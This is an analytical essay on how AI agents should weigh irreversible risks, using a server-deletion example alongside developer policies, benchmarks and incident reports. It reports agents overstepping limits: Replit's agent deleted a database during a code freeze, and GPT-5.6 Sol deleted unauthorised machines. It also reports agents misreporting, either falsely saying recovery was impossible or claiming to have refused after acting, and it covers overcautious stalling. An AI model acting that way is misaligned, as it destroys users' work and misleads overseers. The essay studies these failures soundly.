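Suppose instead that deleting the server's directory has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth 30 million. Deleting is still worth 70 on average. Over 10,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that no such loss happens, in which case always deleting finishes about 350,000 ahead of always moving. But if the possible loss were 40 million, deleting would be worth only 60 on average, less than moving, and would still have a 99% chance of finishing ahead. So a high chance of a better total is not enough to justify a policy when the losses are rare and very large. Losses like these would average out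 only over hundreds of millions of independent tasks.

The agent also has almost no way to check its estimate. If the true chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the expected loss from each deletion would be 300 instead of 30, and deleting would be far worse than leaving the server down. Yet the agent would still have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 deletions without a disaster, so a clean record would be very little evidence of which estimate was right.

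## The view that developers and deployers should fix the limits beforehand

On the fifth view, the developer, which builds the agent, and the deployer, which puts it to work, should decide what the agent may risk long before it starts a task. In the server case, the deployer is the owner's employer. An agent working alone at midnight can't tell whether its 3% estimate should be 2% or 4%, and the view holds that it shouldn't be choosing a risk attitude in those conditions.

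### The case for deciding early

People who set limits in advance can do research and testing that the agent can't, because the agent has only one night and whatever it can find on the disk. A developer can study thousands of past restorations, consult lawyers and test a rule before releasing it. A deployer can find out which of its directories have no second copy.

Employers already set limits like this for human staff. A clerk who may spend up to $500 without approval doesn't need to work out how much risk the shareholders would accept before she orders a printer, because someone with authority has already chosen that figure.

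The owner also knows what to expect when the limits are fixed. If she knows that the agent never deletes files it didn't create, she can clear some space before going to bed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, adds that clear rules make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Suppose a text file on the server claims that the owner doesn't mind losing the directory. An agent that estimates her attitude might count this as evidence, no matter who wrote it, but an agent with a fixed ban on deletion would keep the directory regardless.

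Fixing the limits beforehand also makes it clearer who answers for a loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps", in which an agent does harm and nobody can be held accountable. If the agent improvises and destroys the archive, the developer can say it never told the agent to take that chance. If the developer had allowed any deletion with less than a 5% chance of permanent loss, and this deletion met that limit, the developer would have chosen to permit it and the owner could ask the developer why.

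### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

How much a developer should fix depends on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good outcomes, and its developer should set its attitude to risk or at least constrain it tightly. A proxy would try the fashionable restaurant for Nate and book the mediocre one for Kate, while a tool would apply the same attitude to both users. In Thoma's terms, the proxy is deferential and the tool is closer to the position that requires one particular attitude.

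Clatterbuck and colleagues look to human professions for guidance and think the right model depends on the context. The American Bar Association holds lawyers to explicit professional standards, while a personal assistant and a client can mostly set their own terms. The differences reflect the stakes, how voluntary the relationship is, and whom else it affects. By these criteria, an agent that books restaurants resembles a personal assistant, and one that manages hospital records resembles a lawyer. If the files are the server owner's alone, she could reasonably want a proxy. But if the archive belongs to a colleague, a proxy that copied her boldness would be putting his files at risk.

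The choice also depends on how well the agent can read its user. Take the three groups of owners from the best-estimate calculation, of whom 60% had a *w* of 1, 20% had 1.2 and 20% had 2. A tool that always moves the directory is worth 65 to each of them. A perfect proxy would delete for the first group and move for the other two, which is worth 68 on average. Now suppose the proxy misreads a share *m* of the owners in each group and does the opposite of what they would want. Its average value is then

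68 − *m* × (0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 25) = 68 − 8.2*m*

which is less than 65 once *m* exceeds about 37%. An agent that tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. Different measures of risk attitude agree so poorly about the same person that an error rate of 37% is not far-fetched, and most of the loss would come from very cautious owners whom the proxy took for relaxed ones.

### Whether developers should make cautious agents

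Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss whether developers should default to more risk-averse models as a question about what developers owe their users, along with issues of duty of care, negligence and recklessness. They argue that agents with reckless attitudes to risk can expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. An agent may be reckless because it is poorly designed or because it faithfully copies a reckless user, so a developer can't avoid the problem by building a perfect proxy. OpenAI, which sells agents, funded their research.

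A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming someone. Negligence is a failure to take them, and recklessness is knowingly running a serious risk. A developer whose agents always delete the directory knows that about 300 in every 10,000 owners will lose something valuable, even though it doesn't know which ones. A cautious default would spare people a risk they never agreed to. Owners who wanted a bolder agent could change the setting, but changing it wouldn't recover an archive that a bold default had already deleted.

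But a duty of care doesn't always favour caution. In an American case from 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The precaution here is to move the directory instead of deleting it. Moving it adds a 35% chance of a dead server, a burden of 0.35 × 100 = 35, and prevents an expected harm of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. By Hand's formula, a developer whose agent deletes the directory has not been negligent. If the chance of destroying something valuable were 4%, the expected harm would be 40 and the developer would be negligent.

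Hand's formula also leaves out the owner's risk attitude, because it compares averages. A court that used it would hold the developer to the standard of a risk-neutral person, even if the owner was very cautious. So the fear of liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but not to be as careful as their users would like.

The argument for firm limits is stronger when other people could be harmed. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss developers' duties to society separately from their duties to users. The owner may accept a risk to her own archive, but she can't accept one on behalf of a colleague whose files are on the same disk. A developer could therefore let users loosen the limits that protect only themselves and keep the rest fixed.

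### Anthropic's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to cultivate a model's judgement rather than give it strict rules. Rule writers can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may do harm where the rule no longer serves its purpose. They also think that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. A model that learned always to recommend professional help, even to people who wouldn't benefit, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is helping. An agent that learned never to delete anything might likewise become defensive in quite different tasks. Anthropic presents this concern as its current understanding, and it applies only to limits that a model learns in training. A deployer can use a file permission to block deletion without changing the model's character.

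Askell and Carlsmith do think firm rules make sense when errors would be severe, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Deleting what may be the only copy of an archive plausibly meets the first two conditions, while emptying a temporary folder usually meets none.

Anthropic's warning that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe is compatible with another remark by Askell and Carlsmith, that a "null action" is rarely harmful, because that remark is about cases in which Anthropic itself tells Claude to pause or stop. They want Claude to comply even if it disagrees, because the power to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. If Anthropic told the agent to stop halfway through moving the directory, it should stop, even though the owner might miss her meeting. But if nobody has told it to stop,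 it can't assume that leaving the server down is the safe choice. Stopping does more damage if the agent has been removing each file as it goes instead of copying the whole directory first, because half the archive is then left on each disk.

For now, Anthropic ranks respect for this kind of oversight above Claude's broader ethics, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or values. The same reasoning supports outside limits on risk, since if training had made an agent reckless, its own judgement would be a poor safeguard. Anthropic advises against severe or irreversible harm, but someone must still judge whether losing an archive worth ten working servers is severe enough to rule out taking a 3% chance of it.

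Deployers, whom Anthropic calls operators, can restrict or expand Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits the operator sets. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be warier of requests to loosen a default than of requests to be more conservative. If the agent gets an unverified message, supposedly from the owner's employer, it can more readily follow an instruction to leave old directories alone than one to delete them. Being less wary of requests for caution makes sense when extra caution is harmless, but on this server a forged request for caution could make the owner miss her meeting.

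### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents on 12 September 2025. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found this version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) required every agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with its user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause, including how much time and money it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that software could enforce it. The agent must not go beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be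 in the user's best interest, but it can ask for a wider one. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope.

In the 2026 version, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London, and it must never exceed either. For the server, a scope set before the owner went to bed might allow the agent to read the backups, move files and send messages, but not to delete anything.

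Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The timer can run out before the agent finishes its task. If this happens at 2 a.m., when the move needs only a few more minutes, the owner is asleep and can't extend the timer, so she loses the meeting.

A scope that doesn't mention old directories is a harder case. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to assume that users have preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. That is closer to the best-estimate view than to Buchak's cautious default. If the user's preferred trade-off is unclear, the agent should ask when practical. If the agent is still uncertain, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that nobody approved.

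Moving the directory does fairly well by this standard. For each of the three groups of owners, it is at most 5 worse than the option they would have chosen, whereas deleting is 25 worse for the most cautious group. But nobody approved a 35% chance of server failure either, and OpenAI leaves the agent to judge which risks are significant.

OpenAI also told agents that are unsure of a user's goals or values to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. If losing the archive is the only irreversible cost, deleting has an expected irreversible cost of 30 and moving has none. But the owner can't get her meeting back either, and if that counts, moving has an expected irreversible cost of 35, so the agent should delete.

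One of its examples suggests that OpenAI was thinking only of the archive kind of loss. A user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. Archiving emails doesn't make anyone miss a meeting, so the example avoids the conflict. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about many of the new examples in the 2026 version. He thinks several considerations all support the same answer in each, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

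The 2026 version changes who can override the rule on side effects. In 2025 it was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, which under the 2025 definitions users and developers could explicitly override. The owner could tell the agent to delete whatever it needs to, and the rule would no longer prevent this. The change may matter less than it seems, because the older rule already applied within a scope that the user had helped to define. Still, it moves OpenAI's agents slightly away from the tool model and towards the proxy model.

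Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. But a written boundary doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It also notes that one of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Anthropic likewise concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

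### What deployers can enforce

Deployers can put some limits into the software around the agent, where they don't depend on the model behaving well. The table shows how four common kinds of limit apply to the server.

| Limit | How it works | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Software blocks payments above a set total | The agent can rent storage only if the price is under the cap |
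| Read-only access | The agent can open files but not change them | Protects the archive, but the agent can only message the owner |
| Protected data | The agent can't alter certain directories | Protects the archive only if someone put it on the list |
| Permission mode | A setting determines which actions need approval | If only deletion needs approval, the agent can still move the directory |

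Products already include limits of this kind. Before an agent can pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, the user must review the merchant, the items and the total, then authorise the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*. Permission modes can also loosen control. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, the agent edits a program without asking because the user has chosen to have code changes applied automatically. A mode that asks about everything gives the user more control only if she still reads the requests.

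A badly chosen limit can make things worse. With read-only access, the agent can only send a message, which is worth 30, less than half as much as moving the directory. A cap on one kind of loss can also lead the agent to risk another. Suppose it could rent extra storage for a price worth 20 to the owner and be certain of restoring the server. That plan is worth 80, more than any other. If a spending cap of 10 rules it out, the best remaining plan for a risk-neutral owner is to message her and delete the directory if she doesn't reply, which is worth 79 but carries a 2.1% chance of losing something valuable.

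The deployer needs a limit on total risk as well as on each action, since small risks add up over many actions. The London trip similarly has one budget for everything rather than a cap on each booking.

A deployer can often do more by preparing for the night than by restricting the agent. Suppose it makes regular backups and tests that it can restore them, which cuts the chance of destroying the only copy of something valuable from 3% to 0.3%. Deleting is then worth 100 − 3*w*, which beats the 65 from moving unless *w* exceeds about 11.7. Almost any owner would want the directory deleted, so the agent would no longer need to know her attitude to risk. Spare disk space would be better still, since the agent could leave the directory where it is.

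### Cases the limits don't settle

Nobody can write limits for every situation. A ban on deleting files that the agent didn't create would stop it from clearing a useless cache, even if clearing it would free enough space to save the meeting. The same ban would let it move the archive to a disk that another program wipes every night. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* accepts that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

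Its own examples show why, because they require the model to recognise limits that the user never stated. Clubic describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. In one case the model must still stop because of a matter involving bank details. Another user tells it to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

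A single setting also can't suit everyone. Deployers can adjust for some differences, so a hospital could ban deletion while a design studio allowed it. But people within one hospital differ too, and if the employer turns off the setting that lets employees adjust the agent, those willing to accept more risk have no way to tell it.

Even a good limit doesn't always settle what the agent should do within it. If the deployer bans deletion and the agent can't rent storage, messaging the owner while moving the directory is best whatever her attitude to risk, because it gives the best chance of a working server. But if the agent may spend up to 25 on storage, it can either rent space and get 80 for certain, or message the owner while moving the directory and have a 75.5% chance of 100. A risk-neutral or cautious owner would want it to rent. The bold owner, with r(p) = √p, would score the gamble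 at 86.9 and prefer it. So the agent still needs to know the owner's attitude to risk, even though the archive is no longer at stake.

Whoever sets the limits must also decide without knowing how much risk each principal will accept. A developer choosing between a 2% and a 5% limit on the risk of permanent loss is deciding whether agents may delete directories like this one for people it has never met. It could choose the limit that the most cautious reasonable owner would want, or the one that does best on average, and it needs one of the other views to decide between them. But the developer has more time to think than the agent does, and people can question its decision afterwards.

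People harmed by an agent's action may still struggle to find someone who will accept the blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe responsibility as shared among users, developers and agents, and operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use. Suppose the developer's default allowed deletion, the employer gave the agent permission to delete, and the owner of an archive switched off the approval prompts. If the agent then deletes the archive, the developer can point to the employer's permission, and the employer can point to the owner's settings.

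## Whether agents can tell what can be undone, and hold back

Every cautious default relies on the agent to recognise a risky step and hold back from it. An agent can fail at either. On the server, it might delete the directory because a faulty backup index lists another copy. Or it might find no other copy and delete the directory anyway because nine o'clock is close. The owner loses her archive in both cases, but better information about the backups would have prevented only the first loss.

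### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that the agent had deleted his live database the day before, despite the freeze. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. SFist (2025) reported that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

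When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier version, would not work, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and the rollback did work. The accounts agree that he got the data back but differ on the method. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, spoke of a one-click restore from backups. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

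The agent ignored instructions and was also wrong about whether the deletion could be undone. But it made that mistake after the deletion, when it overstated the damage by saying that recovery was impossible. Nobody knows whether it considered recovery before it ran the command. If it already believed that the deletion would be permanent, it recognised the danger and went ahead.

The agent's own explanation doesn't settle this. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking" when he asked why it had happened. It also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when prompted to score itself. A language model can write a plausible story about a mistake without reliable access to its cause, and this one had just given a confident but false account of the backups.

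Exaggerating the damage can be harmful too. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore. On the server, an agent that wrongly thought a backed-up directory was irreplaceable would move it, which is worth 65, instead of deleting it, which is worth 100.

### Data losses in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, describes a case from OpenAI staff's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find machines with those names, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected. Sol's main error was misreading its authority, since it would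 have been wrong to touch those machines even if every file on them had a backup.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes losses that users outside the company reported in the same month. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. A second agent working under Sol received an incorrect or incomplete file path and started deleting his home directory. He recovered from backups. Sol again exceeded its authority by starting the clean-up, and the wrong path led to a mistake about which files were being deleted. Neither error shows that an agent misjudged what could be undone.

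Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said that Sol had damaged a live database. His screenshot shows a message from the model that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. That comes closer to a misjudgement of consequences, but the agent may have misjudged what the tests would do, or it may have understood the tests and mistaken the live database for a practice one. eWeek notes that nobody has confirmed a single underlying flaw.

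OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding to models being too eager to finish and treating any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. That describes poor restraint more than poor knowledge of what can be undone. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although the absolute rate was low.

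### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

OpenAI built a test to measure how often a coding model preserves a user's changes and avoids destroying data, which a few incidents can't show. Overwriting the user's changes counts as a failure. OpenAI built the test after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that an ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy work. To train against this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

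The table gives the share of runs that passed. The figures for the three oldest models come from OwnYourAI, which reproduces the results from the February card. Those for the later models come from OpenAI's cards, including the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | System card | Avoided destructive action | Avoided it and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
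| GPT-5-Codex | February 2026 | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | February 2026 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | February 2026 | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
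| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Avoidance rose steeply until April and then fell slightly. The fall may be partly due to a change in prompts. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but it dropped them for GPT-5.6 because it wanted the models to be careful without them. If that change contributed to the fall, some of the earlier models' care came from the prompts.

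An agent that changed nothing would score perfectly on avoidance. To score in the last column, an agent must also complete the task, and there GPT-5.5 and Sol are tied at 0.44. Only about half of Sol's careful runs produced a correct result. OpenAI describes the tasks as challenging, so many of those failures may be due to difficulty rather than excessive caution.

A harder test measures whether a model can undo its own changes after a long session without disturbing what the user did in the meantime.

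| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Scores on this test have generally risen, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on both parts, despite being much better at avoiding destructive actions. Learning to leave a user's edits alone during a task didn't teach it to tell those edits from its own during cleanup.

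This matters for the advice to start with what can be undone, because a step is reversible only if someone can in fact reverse it. Suppose the agent loses the directory in one move out of ten. Moving then carries an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 3 and is worth 62 instead of 65. It beats deleting only if the owner's loss weight *w* exceeds about 1.30, up from 1.17. Moving one directory is much easier than undoing a long coding session, so the real failure rate should be well below GPT-5.5's 48%, but a developer would have to measure it.

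GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better than Sol in several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Tenten, a site for developers, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use safety test fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. OpenAI also reports a fall from 48% to 0% in a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. That test measures respect for authority, but it doesn't measure whether the model can tell what can be undone.

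There are two reasons for caution about these gains. First, a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work, and OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Second, Astra may just act less. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely to stop and ask a question than users may expect, in cases where they would want it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Without a score for cases in which Astra should have gone ahead, we can't tell how much of the fall in harmful actions comes from better judgement.

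### A benchmark that requires agents to act as well as stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one change makes it wrong to carry out the second. The change might be a missing detail, a contradiction between two records, a broken tool or a risk that emerges halfway through. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and abstains from the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%.

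To abstain, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. Stopping silently counts as a failure. In tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, software also checks whether the agent took the critical action, regardless of what it claims.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both | Passed both, high-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
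| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 24.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place but had opposite weaknesses. Gemini went ahead too often, while Claude was the only model better at abstaining than at acting. Claude would have placed far ahead on a test of abstention alone, but behind Gemini on a test of task completion.

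Newer models did not consistently do better. Newer Claude models abstained more accurately than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting and worse at abstaining. These results cover models available by May 2026, so they don't include Astra.

Agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of such tasks and 62.0% of tasks that only required a report. This is indirect evidence about reversibility, since many changes are easy to reverse. But an agent that first considered what it could undo should hesitate more before deleting a file than before summarising one, and on average these agents didn't.

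Some of the failures look like poor restraint. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly continued had already received the warning sign from one of their tools. This doesn't prove that they all understood it, because a model can receive a warning without it affecting its reasoning. But in a few cases they plainly did understand. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500.

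Others look like failures to think ahead. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller without a seat. Cancelling was harmful only because the models hadn't yet found out whether they could get a replacement, so checking first would have avoided the problem.

In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the action or gave the forbidden answer, then claimed to have refused. On the server, the agent would tell the owner that her directory was untouched when it was gone, and she might not look for a backup until it was too late.

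### What this means for the five defaults

The results strengthen the case for limits enforced by software, because those work even when the agent's judgement fails. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Many rolled back or deleted correct work. Adding a gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent produced evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this damage by about 72%, although agents still often accepted the false accusation. Tenten's figures also support such limits. Sol's rate of unintended behaviour was 4.3% when its actions were automatically reviewed, so the review achieved most of the improvement that Astra achieved by being a better model. After the deletion, Replit also separated practice databases from live ones so that an agent's mistake in one couldn't affect the other.

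Agents also do well when someone has told them which actions need approval. In OpenAI's computer-use tests, which give the model a written confirmation policy, Sol scored 0.98 on payments, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other actions. These results support having agents escalate, provided the developer or deployer decides beforehand what to escalate. Relying on the agent to notice an unlisted danger is a weaker safeguard.

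But someone still has to write the list. In the system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs a person's approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might submit an order, so in hard cases like this a language model judges whether to ask.

Labels can also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels with the hints that tool makers supply and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the makers' hints would have let an agent proceed where Waghmare and Sufi's labels required approval, and for 41 the reverse was true. Neither set is reliable enough to check the other against. One AI suggestion in their review rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it did not account for an option to write the results to a file.

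This evidence supports the preference for reversible steps more strongly when the reversibility doesn't depend on the agent. Lemkin and Kudish both recovered using backups that their agents hadn't made. An instruction to "prefer what can be undone" would have helped Lemkin less than the backups did, because his agent didn't recognize that its own platform could undo the deletion.

Assuming a cautious principal and acting on a best estimate share a weakness because both rely on the agent's own probabilities. Buchak's formula and the expected value of deletion are only as accurate as the 3% estimate they use. An agent that can't tell whether a rollback exists is unlikely to distinguish a 3% chance of permanent loss from a 4% one, and a difference that small can reverse the choice.

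### A test that would separate judgement from restraint

A baseline in *POLAR* tests judgement alone by showing a model the name of a tool and the details of a proposed call, and requiring a one-word answer, "reversible" or "irreversible". The model has no task to finish, so a tendency to push ahead can't distort its answer. But the right answer often depends on facts outside the call, such as whether anyone has tested the backup.

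The tester also needs to know the right answer, and the most dependable way to get it is to attempt the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few tools. They had labelled a Git commit (a saved version of a project) as fully restorable, but the documented way of undoing it failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress. They also found that reopening a closed browser tab could restore text in a simple form but lose text in a richer editor in the same browser.

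A better test would build on the paired design of Liu and colleagues. Two servers would be identical except that one has a working backup of the directory, while the other has no backup and clear signs that the files matter. To pass, the agent would have to delete the directory on the first server and not delete it on the second. When the agent is about to choose, the tester would copy its state and ask the copy whether the deletion could be undone, so that the question couldn't make the original agent more careful.

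In further runs, the tester would tell the agent before it acted whether a backup existed. Suppose an agent deletes the unprotected directory in 40 runs out of 100, but in only 10 out of 100 when told that nobody could restore it. About 30 of the original deletions would then be due to misjudging whether the directory could be restored, and the other 10 to a failure to hold back. The same agent should still delete the backed-up directory when told that a backup exists. If it stops doing so, mentioning backups has only made it more cautious overall.

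The agent's written reasoning could also be evidence of what it knew. OpenAI found that Sol spelled out planned deletions more explicitly than its predecessor did. This is some evidence that Sol knew what it was about to do, but not that it knew the effect was permanent. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this evidence may become less useful.

The test should leave out cases like the original server problem, where the right choice depends on the owner's attitude to risk, because the tester couldn't say which choice was the mistake.

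## What waiting costs when nobody answers

An agent that recognises a risky step and holds back avoids one harm, but it may cause another while it waits. On the overnight server, a pause is worth only 30 because the meeting will go ahead whether or not the owner is awake. That number is invented, but real machines have stopped to wait for instructions that came late, and others have carried on without instructions.

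### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a tool for asking its user multiple-choice questions. In July 2026 some users found that it no longer waited for their answers. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (9 July 2026), one user described how the agent asked which of several approaches to take, then picked one itself while the user was still thinking. This happened three times before the user found the cause, which was that Claude Code now chose an answer and continued working if nobody replied within 60 seconds.

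Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, said he had made the change after hearing from many users that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised and said the timer should have been opt-in from the start and listed in the public changelog. He hadn't meant the questions to be a safety gate, but he realised that some users had come to treat them as one.

The timer had some documentation by then, though not in Anthropic's changelog. On 5 July, Tsukuboshi (2026) explained in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* how to set the timer's length. Anthropic has since announced in its release notes that questions no longer time out by default and that users can switch a timer on.

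A user replying to Thariq claimed that OpenAI's Codex also has a 60-second timeout, that OpenAI refuses to let users disable it, and that some people have modified Codex's open-source code to disable it themselves. This is weak evidence about Codex because it comes from one user, not OpenAI.

Both sides of the dispute had a point. Another commenter described leaving Claude to work on a project that should have taken hours, then returning to find that it had asked a question near the start and done nothing since. Nothing broke, but the user lost hours of working time. A guess is probably better than that delay when the question is which of two code layouts to use, but it isn't better when the question is whether to delete a directory. Claude asked both kinds of question through the same tool, which applied the same timer to both.

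A 60-second timer would also remove most of the benefit of messaging the server's owner. Messaging her and deleting if she doesn't reply is worth 79 when the agent waits as long as it can. If only 1% of owners would reply within a minute, the same plan is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, hardly more than deleting without asking. The agent should base its timer on the deadline.

A timer also runs out whether the person has left or is still thinking. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, complained that the timer could expire while they were typing an answer and erase what they had written. Another Cursor user reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that the agent received a message that the user had skipped the question, when the user had never clicked "Skip". This is worse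 than an ordinary timeout because it gives the agent false evidence that its principal saw the question and chose not to answer.

Making the timer opt-in deals with part of the problem, because a user who switches it on has agreed that the agent may choose when she doesn't answer. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a more cautious option for permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a particular action. With this setting, Claude Code treats any action that would have to wait for approval as refused and carries on with the rest of its turn. If the user is away, the agent skips only that action and gains no permission she withheld.

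### The Cruise crash

Two accidents with driverless cars show the harm a machine's fallback can do, beyond wasting a programmer's time, when the machine is unsure and no person has yet told it what to do. The harm can come from moving or from staying put. Neither accident involved unknown risk tolerance, since nobody doubts that a car should avoid dragging a pedestrian or blocking an ambulance.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

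| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly identified a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to its video and audio |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

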